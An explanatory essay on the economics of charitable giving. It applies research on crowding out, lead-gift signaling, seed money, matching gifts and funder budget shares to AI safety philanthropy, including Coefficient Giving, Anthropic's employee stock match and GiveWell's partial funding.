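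Earlier work by Payne, which Andreoni and colleagues cite, also found that government grants to universities increased private gifts. The university studies support crowding in more than the social services studies do. But alumni have ties to their university that donors to an independent lab usually lack, and many may give for reasons unrelated to research.

Private money can also influence public funders. According to *Financial Disclosure by Contractors and Government Funding Allocation*, federal grants to US research universities became more responsive to earlier private funding after new accounting rules made public universities disclose more about their finances. Heutel, however, found no effect of private gifts on government grants among charities in general. The results may differ because funders pay more attention to each other's decisions when they can see them clearly.

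Philanthropy's effect on other research funding deserves the same scrutiny. At a forum described by URA (2026), an association of research universities, the Science Philanthropy Alliance presented data showing that philanthropy now provides a substantial share of research funding. The Alliance also stressed the need for better data.

### A research group with one large supporter

Suppose a lab's director spends two months a year raising $1 million from a dozen donors. A dominant funder then offers $800,000. The director asks only the three donors who always say yes for the remaining $200,000, then goes back to research. The other nine stop giving because nobody asks them, but anyone who saw only the accounts would think the grant had driven them away.

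The director's choice is reasonable, since two months of a good researcher's time may be worth more than the additional money. It can also help other groups, because some of the $5.64 that a charity raises for each dollar spent on fundraising would otherwise have gone to other charities. In a field as small as AI safety, where many groups approach the same donors, a well-funded lab that stops fundraising may leave more for labs that need it.

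Andreoni and Payne note that fundraisers find the first gift from a donor the hardest to get and repeat gifts much easier. If the lab loses touch with nine donors for three years, it may later have to win them over again, just as its main funder is deciding whether to renew. The lottery's assessors had instructions to look for this sort of dependence, and their checklist covered whether an applicant relied heavily on one source of income and how secure that source was.

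A funder can do more about a grantee that stops asking for donations than about donors who have lost interest. It could pay for a part-time fundraiser, or ask the group to stay in touch with its other supporters. Andreoni and Payne suggest that governments could require charities to match part of a grant with new private gifts. But this rule could harm a group whose donors have lost interest, because the group might lose the grant as well.

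### From government grants to Coefficient Giving

The fundraising result should carry over fairly well to Coefficient Giving, because a director with a full budget has little reason to keep raising money, whoever the funder is. But Andreoni and Payne excluded charities that never reported any fundraising costs. A new lab that has only approached one funder has no other fundraising to cut, so it is more like a lottery applicant with a new project. The best guess is that a grant to such a lab adds roughly its full value to the lab's income.

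Donors' responses are harder to predict. Most people who give to a US food bank don't know about its government grants, but many AI safety donors follow Coefficient's grants closely. Crowding in and crowding out could therefore both be stronger among AI safety donors. Large funders with their own advisers will probably pay more attention to the size of a grant, while small donors who can't assess research themselves will probably pay more attention to Coefficient's approval.

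Coefficient can also usually fill whatever funding gap is left. Heutel found no sign that governments give less when private donors give more, but someone thinking of giving $50,000 to one of Coefficient's grantees has to consider that Coefficient might give less as a result. Such donors might hold back even if they think highly of the group, so estimates from government grants probably understate how much informed donors withdraw from groups that Coefficient is willing to fund in full.

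A grant also can't crowd out more money than other donors give. If a lab receives $4 million from Coefficient and $200,000 from everyone else, another $1 million from Coefficient can crowd out at most $200,000, or 20% of the new grant.

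## What other donors learn from the size of a lead gift

The two donors in the earlier model each gave 4 because both knew that the project was good. Donors to AI safety groups seldom know whether a project is good, but if the largest funder gives first and announces its grant, the others can try to infer the project's quality from the amount.

Announcing a gift raises no extra money if donors already know the charity's quality. Suppose one of the same two donors, who have 12 each, gives first (the leader) and the other gives second (the follower). If the leader could credibly promise to give only once, she would give nothing, because the follower would then give 6 alone. The total would fall from 8 to 6, as the economist Hal Varian described in 1994. But charities accept second gifts, so nobody would believe the promise, and the total would stay at 8. Yet fundraisers work hard to announce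 large gifts early in a campaign. In *The informational value of sequential fundraising*, Vesterlund (2002) argued that they do this because early gifts reveal the charity's quality.

### A leader who investigates

In Vesterlund's model a project is either good or worthless, with equal chances, and only its fundraiser knows which. Both donors value a good project at √(total given), as before, and a worthless one at zero. The game then has five steps:

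1. The fundraiser decides whether to announce the leader's gift.
2. The leader decides whether to pay for an investigation, which always gives the right answer. The follower can't see whether the leader paid.
3. The leader gives.
4. The follower sees the amount, if the fundraiser announced it, and draws a conclusion about the project.
5. The follower gives, and the leader can add to the first gift at the same time.

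If nobody investigates, each donor counts only half of the possible benefit:

√(own consumption) + ½√(total given)

Each donor now gives only until their own consumption is four times the total, *G*, instead of equal to it:

*G* = 2(12 − 4*G*), so *G* ≈ 2.7

A good project would get 8 if the donors knew it was good, so their doubts cost it two thirds of its funding.

Suppose the leader has investigated and found that the project is good. Saying so won't convince the follower, because a leader who hadn't investigated would say the same. Giving 4, the amount the leader would give if both donors knew the quality, won't convince the follower either. The table shows why. It gives the results for a leader who has *not* investigated, assuming the follower takes any gift of 4 or more as proof of quality.

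| Uninformed leader's choice | Leader gives | Follower gives | Total | Value to this leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give honestly | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 4.08 |
| Bluff with 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4.24 |
| Bluff with 5.14 | 5.14 | 3.43 | 8.57 | 4.08 |

A leader who doesn't know the project is good would still gain by bluffing with a gift of 4, so a sensible follower wouldn't trust a gift of that size. Bluffing stops being worthwhile at about 5.1, so only a leader who knows the project is good would give that much or more. This leader is willing to because every unit raised for a good project counts in full. Leaving aside the cost of the investigation, signaling is worth about 5.5 to this leader, while hiding the good news and giving quietly is worth about 5.2.

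A credible signal therefore has to be larger than the gift the leader would make if everyone knew the project's quality. The follower gives a little less than 4 in response, but the total is still about 8.6. A good project gets more money than it would if everyone knew its quality, because the leader has to convince the follower and so can't free-ride.

These results depend on the cost of the investigation. If it costs more than about 2.3, or 19% of the leader's income, the leader doesn't investigate and the total stays at 2.7. If it costs less than 0.6, a second equilibrium is possible, in which the leader investigates but the fundraiser announces nothing. The follower then gives nothing and relies on the leader to pay for the project if it is good, so a good project raises slightly less than 6. Vesterlund considers this outcome less likely, since good projects do better when the fundraiser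 makes an announcement. But something like it could happen in AI safety if small donors assume that Coefficient Giving will find and fund any project that deserves it.

Announced gifts don't change if the follower can investigate too, because the follower expects the leader to have done so already. Relying on the leader is efficient in the model, where the leader is always right. A real funder makes mistakes, and every donor who relied on it instead of investigating then repeats them.

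Vesterlund also suggests that fundraisers for a good project raise the most if they first ask the richest donor, or the one who cares most. Fundraisers for a weak project have to do the same, since asking anyone else first would reveal its weakness. By this logic, an AI safety lab that collects money from small donors before approaching Coefficient might seem to be avoiding scrutiny, even if it only wanted some independence.

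### The temptation to exaggerate

In this model, a leader who finds that a project is worthless gives nothing, because nobody gains by luring others into funding it. But most weak projects are worth something, and Andreoni (2006), in *Leadership Giving in Charitable Fund-Raising*, showed that this gives even a well-informed leader a reason to mislead. If the project is mediocre, the leader would like others to think it excellent, because they would give more and the leader would share the benefit.

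The earlier numbers also apply if a mediocre project is worth ½√(total given) for certain. That equals the expected value of a 50% chance of a good project, so a leader who knows the project is mediocre has the same incentive to bluff as one who hasn't investigated. A gift of 4 could again be a bluff, and a leader with an excellent project has to give about 5.1 to distinguish it from a mediocre one.

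Andreoni's version fits a dominant funder better. Few donors doubt that Coefficient's staff investigate their grantees, but a donor might well wonder whether the staff would oversell a group they want others to help fund.

Andreoni's model also predicts that, if everyone has the same tastes, the richest donor will lead, because that donor misses the money least. For the same reason, a rich leader has to give more to convince others that quality is high. A $50,000 gift from Good Ventures would be a very weak signal, even though it would be a strong one from a schoolteacher. Anyone who signals high quality must cut their own consumption to the same level, so a leader with $1 million more has to give $1 million more.

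A foundation doesn't give up consumption when it makes a grant, but Andreoni argues that a large grant is still a credible signal because the foundation's budget is fixed, so funding one project means giving up others. If so, the signal should weaken when a funder has more money than projects it likes. Unless the supply of good projects has grown as fast as Coefficient's AI safety budget, a grant of a given size from Coefficient is now weaker evidence of a project's quality than it was a year ago.

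The model also has the odd implication that followers would turn down even a free report on the project, since the leader has to give so much only because they are uninformed. Real donors are surely not that calculating. The model's prediction of delay is more plausible. If donors don't know how costly an investigation would be for the others, each may wait in the hope that somebody else will do it. A foundation with its own experts can end the wait, which helps a new group.

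### Seed money by post

In *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, List and Lucking-Reiley (2002) tested whether a larger lead gift brings in more money. On behalf of a new environmental policy center at a university, they wrote to 3,000 households in central Florida that had incomes above $70,000 and had given to charity before. They split the households into six groups of 500 and asked each group to help buy a $3,000 computer. Depending on the group, the letter said that the center had already raised 10%, 33% or 67% of the cost. Half of the letters also promised a refund if the group missed its target.

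| Already raised | Households that gave | Average gift | Total, no refund offer | Total, refund offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% ($300) | 3.7% | $16 | $202 | $379 |
| 33% ($1,000) | 6.4% | $26 | $805 | $863 |
| 67% ($2,000) | 8.2% | $40 | $1,485 | $1,775 |

More seed money brought in more donors and larger gifts. Increasing it from $300 to $2,000 raised the average group's total donations from $291 to $1,630, so each extra dollar of seed money crowded in about 79 cents.

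Seed money made about as much difference to the groups that had a refund offer as to the groups that didn't. The fixed-cost theory, in which a lead gift reassures donors that a project will reach its minimum, doesn't explain this well. A refund offer gives the same reassurance, so under that theory seed money should have made little difference to the groups that had one.

List and Lucking-Reiley think Vesterlund's explanation is promising, but the letters didn't say who had provided the seed money, so readers had no particular reason to think an expert had examined the center. They may instead have taken the seed money as a hint about how much people ought to give, or felt that their $40 mattered more with only $1,000 left to raise. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because more seed money always meant a smaller remaining target.

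### Leaders and followers in the laboratory

Some people copy a generous leader out of fairness, whatever they think of the project. In *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games*, Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007) ran an experiment with 192 students to separate this motive from signaling. In each of 18 rounds, a leader and a follower could each keep 40 pence or contribute it. A contribution paid each player 0, 30 or 60 pence, with equal probability, and the leader always knew the amount. At 60 pence, contributing was the best choice for both players. At 30 pence, it cost the contributor a net 10 pence but gave the other player 30.

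The researchers varied whether the follower knew the value and whether the follower saw the leader's choice before deciding.

| | Follower doesn't see leader's choice | Follower sees leader's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Only the leader knows the value | 77 | 117 |
| Both know the value | 87 | 81 |

The figures are average contributions per session, out of a possible 216. Seeing the leader's choice raised contributions by about half when the follower didn't know the value, but made no significant difference when the follower already knew it. Fairness therefore can't explain much of the increase.

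Leaders also exaggerated, much as Andreoni's theory predicts. When only the leaders knew that a contribution was worth 30 pence, 15% of them contributed if the follower couldn't see and 75% if the follower could. Followers would have earned more by keeping their 40 pence in those rounds, but they couldn't tell a 30-pence round from a 60-pence one. They copied 81% of contributions and still gained on average by doing so. Both players earned more as a result, so some exaggeration can be good for everyone.

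In *After you*, Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2005) let some of their 144 participants vote, before anyone knew the value, on whether the informed player should lead by deciding first, with the choice visible to the other player. Both players had to agree, and in 81% of pairs they did. In those pairs, followers contributed 85% of the time after the leader had contributed and 4% of the time after the leader hadn't. Informed players made nearly all the objections, and those who objected later in the experiment had seen somewhat fewer followers copy them early on. The two laboratory studies share part of their data, so they are not fully independent tests.

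Players in both studies could contribute only everything or nothing, so the results show that followers treat a gift as information, but not that they learn more from a larger gift, which is the part of the theory that matters most to a funder deciding between $600,000 and $1 million.

### The Gates Foundation's name

The best field evidence on how a lead donor's identity, rather than the size of the gift, affects other donors comes from TechnoServe, a charity that helps farmers and small businesses in poor countries. In *How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People's Donations*, Karlan and List (2020) worked with the charity to send letters to 61,466 people who had never given to it. Every letter promised that a donor would add $2 to each $1 given. Half named the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation as that donor, and the rest did not name the donor.

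Over three months, 1.06% of people gave if the letter named the foundation and 0.84% if it didn't. Letters with the name raised an average of 44 cents each, compared with 31 cents for those without it. People whose letter named the foundation were also more likely to give between the fourth month and the seventh year. In a separate experiment with 51,971 past donors, the Gates match raised the share who gave to 0.86%, from 0.47% with no match. This makes it less likely that the anonymous offer had just put people off, although past donors may react differently from strangers.

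The foundation's name had roughly five times as much effect on people who had previously given to poverty charities that the foundation supported. According to a national survey, donors to poverty charities are more likely to know what the foundation does. Karlan and List therefore suspect that donors took the match as a sign of quality.

Their more direct tests of this idea gave weaker results. They described TechnoServe to a national sample and asked people to rate it. Hearing that the Gates Foundation was a major donor raised the share who rated it "very good" or "excellent" from 27% to 35%, but the average score on the five-point scale hardly changed. The improvement came only from people who had *not* also heard that the foundation had researched TechnoServe before giving, which is surprising because mentioning the research should have helped if donors care about it.

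In another test, the rating site Charity Navigator showed some visitors a list of child malnutrition charities labeled as the foundation's picks, and showed others the same list without the label. The labeled list raised more than twice as much per visitor, but about the same share of visitors gave in both groups. If the million visitors were split evenly, each group had only about 40 donors, so one or two large gifts could have produced the difference.

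The TechnoServe result could have other explanations. A famous name attracts attention, and some people may like to give where Bill Gates gives. The lasting effect could also come from habit, since people who have given once are easier to persuade again. These explanations matter less for Coefficient, which has few fans outside its own fields, but small donors in AI safety might still copy it out of loyalty or a wish to belong.

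Richer donors also seem to respond to quality. In *A Glimpse into the World of High Capacity Givers*, Levin, Levitt and List report that signals of a program's quality influenced how much wealthy donors to a university gave, often after a delay, while the price of giving mattered little. Their experiment included more than 5,000 donors, who resemble the larger AI safety donors more than the recipients of TechnoServe's letters do.

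Together, the experiments make it fairly likely that a respected funder's support brings in other money, partly because other donors take it as a sign of quality. They provide much weaker evidence about the effect of the grant's size, because the Florida letters varied the amount without naming a donor, while the TechnoServe letters kept the amount fixed and varied the donor.

### When the leader could pay for everything

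The leader in Vesterlund's model would never want to pay for the whole project alone, but a dominant funder often could. When such a funder gives $600,000 to a group that asked for $1 million, other donors can compare the grant with the full amount the funder chose not to give.

Suppose half of all applicants are good and half are poor, and donors know how often the funder makes each decision. The percentages in the two middle columns are invented.

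| Funder's decision | Good projects | Poor projects | Chance that the project is good, given the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full funding | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| Partial funding | 30% | 40% | 43% |
| No funding | 10% | 50% | 17% |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule. Out of 100 good and 100 poor projects, 30 good ones and 40 poor ones get partial funding, so a partly funded project has a 30/70, or 43%, chance of being good, down from 50% before the decision. The partial grant therefore gives the project money but makes other donors less confident that it is good.

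If full funding raises other donors' estimate of the chance that a project is good, some other decision by the funder must lower it, because the average estimate across all the funder's possible decisions must equal the original 50%. Partial funding lowers the estimate whenever poor projects are more likely than good ones to get partial grants.

A partial grant can reduce other donors' gifts by more than the grant itself. The two donors with 12 each from the earlier example would give a total of 2.7 to a project with a 50% chance of being good. If the funder grants 1 and the donors' estimate of that chance doesn't change, ordinary crowding out reduces their gifts, but the project still ends up with 2.8. If their estimate also falls to 43%, the project ends up with only 2.1, less than if the funder had never considered it. A partial grant of more than 2.7 would leave the project better off,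 even though both donors would stop giving, so the risk comes from small partial grants. Even a grant of 1 is far better than a refusal, after which the two donors would give a total of only 0.3.

A dominant funder sends its strongest signal in favor of a project by funding it fully. But full funding leaves other donors with nothing to pay for, at least until the project grows or the grant runs out, so they can't easily act on that signal.

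However, funders give partial grants for many reasons unrelated to quality. Andreoni gives two examples. The US National Endowment for the Arts required grantees to find at least as much money elsewhere as it gave them, so it never paid more than half of a project's cost. The Kresge Foundation generally made its grants conditional on money from others, often $2 for each $1 of its own. A theater that gets half of a project's cost from the Endowment has received the maximum share, so the partial grant gives other donors no reason to doubt the project's quality.

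The objection is strong. In the example, suppose the funder cuts a fifth of its full grants to partial ones for reasons unrelated to how much it likes the projects, such as a cap on its share of a group's budget. Partial grants then go to 42% of good projects (30 + 12) and 42% of poor ones (40 + 2), so they are no longer bad news. If the funder cuts more than a fifth, partial funding becomes good news. If it cuts all of them, as the Endowment's rule does, a partly funded project has a 64% chance of being good.

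Other reasons for partial funding that are unrelated to a project's quality don't improve the signal as much. A funder might give partial grants to half of its applicants at random, perhaps to spread its money widely, and treat the rest as before. The chance that a partially funded project is good is then 48%, so the signal is close to neutral but never positive. The signal therefore depends on whether the funder is limiting its share of projects it would gladly have paid for in full or giving small grants without much thought.

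Some evidence suggests that donors don't read partial funding as harshly as in the example. The Florida households could have asked why a university hadn't bought its own $3,000 computer, yet those who heard that the university already had 67% of the money gave the most. But they had no reason to think anyone had judged the project and decided to stop at 67%. List and Lucking-Reiley also speculate that seed money of only 10% might look "too low", and worse than none. They expect gifts to fall again as the share approaches 100%, but they tested neither idea.

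In AI safety, what other donors learn from the size of a Coefficient grant depends on what they know about Coefficient's habits. A donor who sees only the amount can't tell whether it reflects a cap or a lack of enthusiasm. One who knows that Coefficient usually pays half of the budget at similar groups will see 50% as normal and 20% as a warning. If Coefficient publicly committed to paying the same share of every budget, donors would no longer get that warning, but they also couldn't see how enthusiastic Coefficient was. In the example, they could no longer distinguish projects they would have judged 86% likely to be good after seeing full funding from those they would have judged 43% likely to be good.

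## Matching gifts and rules for sharing a budget

A matching gift is any gift whose size depends on what others give, so a funder that always pays half of a budget is in effect offering a match. If the lab raises another $1,000 elsewhere, the funder adds another $1,000. Other donors therefore have a reason to respond to a match differently than they would to seed money.

### A match as a price cut

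In their review of the experiments, Epperson and Reif (2019), in *Matching Subsidies and Voluntary Contributions*, describe a match as a cut in the price of giving. If somebody adds *m* dollars to each dollar a donor gives, then getting one dollar to the charity costs the donor

price = 1/(1 + *m*)

A one-to-one match lowers the price to 50 cents, and a three-to-one match lowers it to 25 cents.

In theory, a match should attract far more money than a grant that costs the same. The two donors from the earlier model have 12 each and know that the project is good. They respond to the two offers like this:

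| Funder's offer | Each donor gives | Funder pays | Total for the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Grant of 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| One-to-one match | 6 | 12 | 24 |

The donors benefit from the grant even if they give nothing, but they benefit from the match only if they give. In the model, donors also give more when the match ratio is better, with each giving 7.2 at two-to-one and 8 at three-to-one.

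The predictions differ for donors with other preferences. Donors who care much less about a project once it has some money may respond to a match by giving less, because the match already provides most of the funding they wanted the project to have. A donor who gives purely for the warm glow ignores the match, because it doesn't change the cost of their own gift.

### What donors do when someone offers a match

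Dean Karlan and John List, who later ran the TechnoServe experiment with the Gates Foundation's name, published the best-known test of matching in 2007. They wrote to past donors to a political nonprofit and offered some of them a match of one, two or three dollars per dollar given. Epperson and Reif report that 1.8% of people gave without a match, and that a match raised this share by 0.4 percentage points. The average donation per letter sent, not counting the match, rose by 19%. Neither the match ratio nor the limit on the match, which ranged from $25,000 to no limit, made a significant difference.

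This weakens the case for generous ratios. Suppose donors would give $100,000 without a match and $119,000 with one, whatever the ratio. At one-to-one, the matching donor pays $119,000 to attract an extra $19,000, or 16 cents per dollar of match. At three-to-one, the same $19,000 costs $357,000, or 5 cents per dollar of match. The charity is still better off at three-to-one because the match is larger. But a funder whose aim is to bring in other donors would do better to offer one-to-one and spend the rest on something else.

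Later experiments had mixed results. Most of the field experiments in the review found that people gave more of their own money when their gifts were matched, but several found no significant effect. None found that raising the match above one-to-one increased total giving further, although one suggests that women may respond to higher ratios.

Experiments consistently find that a rebate returning half of each gift to the donor raises considerably less for charity than a one-to-one match, even though a dollar for the charity costs the donor 50 cents either way. Price alone therefore can't explain how donors respond to matches. Perhaps they like feeling that someone else is giving alongside them.

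A fixed target may weaken the effect of a match. In an experiment with Sierra Club supporters, the organization needed $5,000 for an education program and promised to return the money if it fell short. Supporters gave about 10% less of their own money with a one-to-one match than without one. The difference could be due to chance, but it is plausible because the match halved the amount they needed to give. Many research groups raise money for a fixed annual budget, so their donors may behave more like these supporters than like the donors Karlan and List studied.

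A charity can announce a large gift instead of using it to match other donations. Steffen Huck and Imran Rasul compared the two approaches in 2011 with letters to opera-goers. About as many people gave either way, but those offered a one-to-one match gave 35% less on average than those told only that a lead donor had already given. If a charity announced a $10,000 lead gift and other donors then gave $10,000, it would receive $20,000. With a match, the other donors would give $6,500 and the lead donor would add $6,500, for a total of $13,000, or $16,500 if the charity also received the unused $3,500.

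A later opera experiment had a slightly different result. A match attracted somewhat more donors than an announcement did. The matched donors gave 24% less each, but their combined gifts were about 2% higher. Epperson and Reif don't say which approach works better, but the two-donor model predicted a large advantage for matching, and field experiments have almost never found one.

### Why seed money may look better

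Economists had mostly compared seed money and matches on the assumption that donors know how good the charity is. Krasteva and Saboury's explanation, in *Informative fundraising* (2018), is that donors who don't know may learn something about the charity's quality from whether it asked for seed money or a match.

As in Vesterlund's model, the charity knows its own quality and the lead donor can pay for an investigation. But here the charity asks the lead donor for either seed money or a match, and the other donors see both the kind of gift and its size.

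If the lead donor always knows the charity's quality, good and bad charities both ask for a match, because it limits free-riding and the size of the lead gift reveals their quality anyway. But if the lead donor only sometimes investigates, a good charity can't count on the lead gift to show its quality. It can then ask for seed money instead, even though the other donors will then free-ride more. A weak charity would like to do the same, but risks being found out if the lead donor investigates. In the equilibria that Krasteva and Saboury study, good charities therefore ask for seed money more often than weak ones, and donors come to see the request as a sign of quality.

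The model implies that well-known charities should prefer matches and that good new ones should prefer seed money. It also fits the disappointing results of matching in the field. But donors might have other reasons to respond weakly to a match, such as not believing the match is real.

*The effect of seed money and matching gifts in fundraising* (Saboury, Krasteva and Palma, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment with a fundraiser, a lead donor and a follower. Matching raised almost 10% more in total than seed money. Under matching, the lead donor gave less and the follower gave significantly more, as the free-riding theory predicts. Only 36% of inexperienced fundraisers chose matching, compared with 68% of those who had tried both methods. The players seem to have known how valuable the project was, so the experiment supports the free-riding theory but does not test whether seed money signals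 quality.

Outside donors generally assume that Coefficient Giving investigates its grantees, so they have little reason to read its match as a bad sign. Coefficient also often decides the form of a grant, whereas in the model the charity decides, so a donor who hears that it has offered a lab a match may learn more about Coefficient's policy than about the lab.

### Three ways to share a budget

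Most large funders never announce a match, but other donors still have to guess how the funder will respond to their gifts. Suppose a lab wants $2 million, outside donors are giving $0.8 million, and one of them adds $100,000. The result depends on which rule the dominant funder follows.

| Funder's rule | Funder pays ($ million) | Lab's total ($ million) | Added to the lab per extra outside $1 |
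|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the gap to $2 million | 1.2, then 1.1 | 2.0, then 2.0 | $0 |
| Give a fixed $1.2 million | 1.2, then 1.2 | 2.0, then 2.1 | $1 |
| Pay half of the budget | 0.8, then 0.9 | 1.6, then 1.8 | $2 |

Filling the gap causes complete displacement, so the lab gets nothing extra from the outside donor's $100,000.

The third rule works for any share. If the funder pays a share *s* of the total *T*, outside donors pay the rest, *D*:

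*D* = (1 − *s*)*T*, so *T* = *D*/(1 − *s*)

If a funder pays a fixed share *s* of a total budget *T* and outside donors give *D*, the funder pays *sT*, which equals *D* × *s*/(1 − *s*). Each extra outside dollar therefore brings in another *s*/(1 − *s*) dollars from the funder. A funder that pays a fifth of the budget adds 25 cents, one that pays half adds $1, and one that pays four fifths adds $4.

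The same multiplier applies when donors leave. If the funder pays four fifths of the budget and a donor withdraws $100,000, the lab loses $500,000, whereas it would lose nothing under the gap-filling rule. Gap-filling protects a lab from the loss of outside donors but gives it no reason to look for them. A director who spends a month raising $100,000 gains nothing for the lab if the funder fills gaps, and $200,000 if the funder pays half.

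An outside donor should also ask where the funder's matching money comes from. Say that a dollar does an amount of good *a* at the lab and *b* in the funder's next-best use. If each outside dollar moves *m* dollars of the funder's money to the lab, it is worth

*a* + *m*(*a* − *b*)

where *m* is −1 if the funder fills the gap, 0 if its grant is fixed, and *s*/(1 − *s*) if it pays a fixed share. When the funder fills the gap, this comes to *b*.

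Suppose a dollar is worth 3 when spent on the lab's work (*a*) and 2 when spent on the funder's alternative (*b*). An outside dollar given to the lab is then worth 2 under gap-filling, 3 with a fixed grant and 4 if the funder pays half. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 3, the values are 3, 2 and 1. The match does worst in this case because it draws the funder's money away from something better. If *a* and *b* are equal, the rule makes no difference.

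### Target shares in AI safety

Coefficient Giving has said that many of its top AI safety grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source. It said these targets can create implicit matches, in which $1 from another funder leads Good Ventures to give about $1 more. The match is $1 if Good Ventures supplies exactly half the budget, but only 67 cents if the grantee limits its share to 40%. Open Philanthropy used a similar rule when it aimed to supply about half the budget of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

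A match is more believable when the grantee sets the limit and turns down money above it, because outside donors might otherwise suspect that the funder would quietly make up any shortfall. Policy groups have especially good reasons to set a limit. Coefficient points out that a right-of-center group benefits from having recognizably right-of-center funders, and a group working on European policy benefits from having European ones. More money from Good Ventures can't provide that benefit.

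Coefficient has also occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches to encourage grantees to find other donors. It invites people who give more than $250,000 a year to AI safety to ask about such opportunities, and estimates that it can usually point outside funders to grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grant. It couldn't do this if Good Ventures filled every funding gap, because outside donors would then only be funding Good Ventures' marginal grants. The estimate seems to include the implicit matches, so multiplying it by the match would count the match twice.

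US tax law gives charities another reason to limit any one funder's share. To count as a public charity, a group that relies on donations normally must get at least a third of its support over five years from the public. Under this public support test, gifts from any one person, company or private foundation count as public support only up to 2% of the group's total support.

Suppose a lab raises $10 million over five years, $8 million of it from one private foundation. Only $200,000 of the foundation's money counts as public support. The lab's public support is therefore 22% if the other $2 million came from small donors, but only 4% if it all came from one rich donor. A lab with less than a third of its support from the public can still pass with as little as 10% if it can show, among other things, that it is actively trying to attract public support. A lab that fails both tests can become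 a private foundation, which means stricter rules, a tax on its investment income and less generous deductions for many of its donors.

If all the other donors are small, a private foundation can pay about 69% of a lab's budget before the lab's public support falls below a third. At that limit, the foundation gives about $2.19 for each dollar from other donors. However, money from another public charity generally counts in full as public support, so whether a lab meets the one-third threshold may depend on which of the organizations Coefficient works with pays the grant.

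### Matches that someone would pay anyway

Many donors suspect that the matching money would be given anyway. If a foundation promises to match gifts up to $100,000 but would give the $100,000 regardless, another donor's dollar adds $1, not $2. Several of the matching campaigns in Epperson and Reif's review didn't use up the money on offer, and Epperson and Reif note that a charity might get the rest after the campaign ends. If so, the charity benefits, but donors' gifts didn't increase the amount the funder gave.

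Even a real match may add nothing to an individual donor's gift. Suppose the match is capped at $100,000 and other people are going to give $150,000. They will use up the whole match, so a further $100 adds only $100. The match affects the value of a gift only if the campaign would otherwise fall short of the cap. A donor can therefore ask the charity how much it expects to raise and what happens to any matching money left over.

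Implicit matches are open to the same doubt. Suppose Coefficient has a rule of paying half of a lab's budget, and outside gifts drop from $0.8 million to $0.4 million. Coefficient should then halve its own grant, leaving the lab with $0.8 million instead of $1.6 million. But if it thinks highly of the lab, it will be tempted to cover the shortfall. If it does this whenever outside gifts fall, it isn't really matching them, and other donors will eventually notice.

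Anthropic matches its employees' donations of stock, and the match may become the largest in the field's history. According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), the company adds three shares for each share that longer-tenured employees pledge and one for each that newer employees pledge. About half of the staff take part. Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, has offered recruits a one-to-one match on up to 25% of their equity grant.

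Canelakes cites an estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which the company would match with roughly $53 billion at $95 a share. That averages $2.30 per dollar pledged, which implies that about two thirds of the pledged stock qualifies for the three-to-one rate. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), so the money will take time to arrive. Stock is also volatile, and the price had fallen below $88 by November 23.

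Anthropic would presumably have kept those shares otherwise, so its match adds new money to charity, which a foundation's match often doesn't. But Anthropic matches the pledge regardless of which charity eventually gets the money. A lab that persuades an employee to choose it over another charity therefore receives the matched money without causing Anthropic to give more. The match also carries no signal about the lab, since Anthropic didn't choose the lab.

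A donation can be matched more than once. Suppose an employee pledges $25,000 of stock at three-to-one and sends the resulting $100,000 to a lab where Coefficient pays half the budget, so Coefficient adds another $100,000. The employee could claim that $25,000 had raised $200,000. Coefficient could claim that its $100,000 had raised the same $200,000, if the employee gave because of Coefficient's offer. Each claim may be fair on its own, but together they add up to $400,000, twice what the lab received.

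### GiveWell and partial funding

At the end of 2015, GiveWell recommended that Good Ventures fund only part of what GiveWell's top charities could use. Both Good Ventures and GiveWell's smaller donors wanted the charities to have the money, but each would have liked the other to provide it, leaving more for their other priorities. Splitting the cost was a compromise between filling every gap, which would have made the smaller donors' gifts pointless for the charities, and giving nothing, which would have left good programs short of money.

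Hoffman (2017), in *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, found it strange that one foundation's plan to give away around $10 billion wasn't enough to fund these charities fully. GiveWell had objected that promising to fill any gap would be deceptive, because people would give believing they were saving lives at GiveWell's published cost per life. Hoffman replied that by this logic it would be unethical to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do best over time by cooperating even though each could gain in any one round by refusing to cooperate. Hoffman added that anyone who took the published costs literally had already been misled.

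GiveWell could avoid deceiving donors by telling them that Good Ventures would cover whatever they didn't. The harder problem is that many donors would then stop giving. This is a practical drawback to weigh against leaving programs unfunded, but it doesn't make filling the gap dishonest.

Hoffman also argued that if the split depended on the donors' size, Good Ventures' fair share would be more than 80% instead of half. Suppose the smaller donors give $20 million. If Good Ventures pays half of the total, the charities get $40 million. If it pays 80%, they get $100 million. The charities would be worse off under the 80% rule only if the smaller donors cut their gifts by more than 60%, to below $8 million. So the fear of driving away smaller donors is a weak argument for stopping at half.

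A better argument is that Good Ventures had other uses for the money, including giving it away later. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) presents the decision in these terms, as a question of how much a young foundation should give. It is disputed whether GiveWell also thought full funding would be unfair. In *All of BenHoffman's Comments + Replies*, a commenter objected that GiveWell had never said this, and Hoffman replied that the original posts were so long because they were meant to answer every such claim at once.

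GiveWell and Good Ventures dropped this approach in 2016. Good Ventures began to set a budget for GiveWell's top charities that reflected its total giving rather than the charities' funding gaps. This is close to the fixed-grant rule, under which a dollar from a small donor raises a charity's total funding by a dollar.

### The $1 billion for GiveWell

In July 2026, Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures raised their 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. GiveWell had granted $418 million in 2025 and expected to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026, so one funder had committed about as much as GiveWell expected to grant that year. A donor about to give GiveWell $1,000 could reasonably wonder whether the gift would still make a difference.

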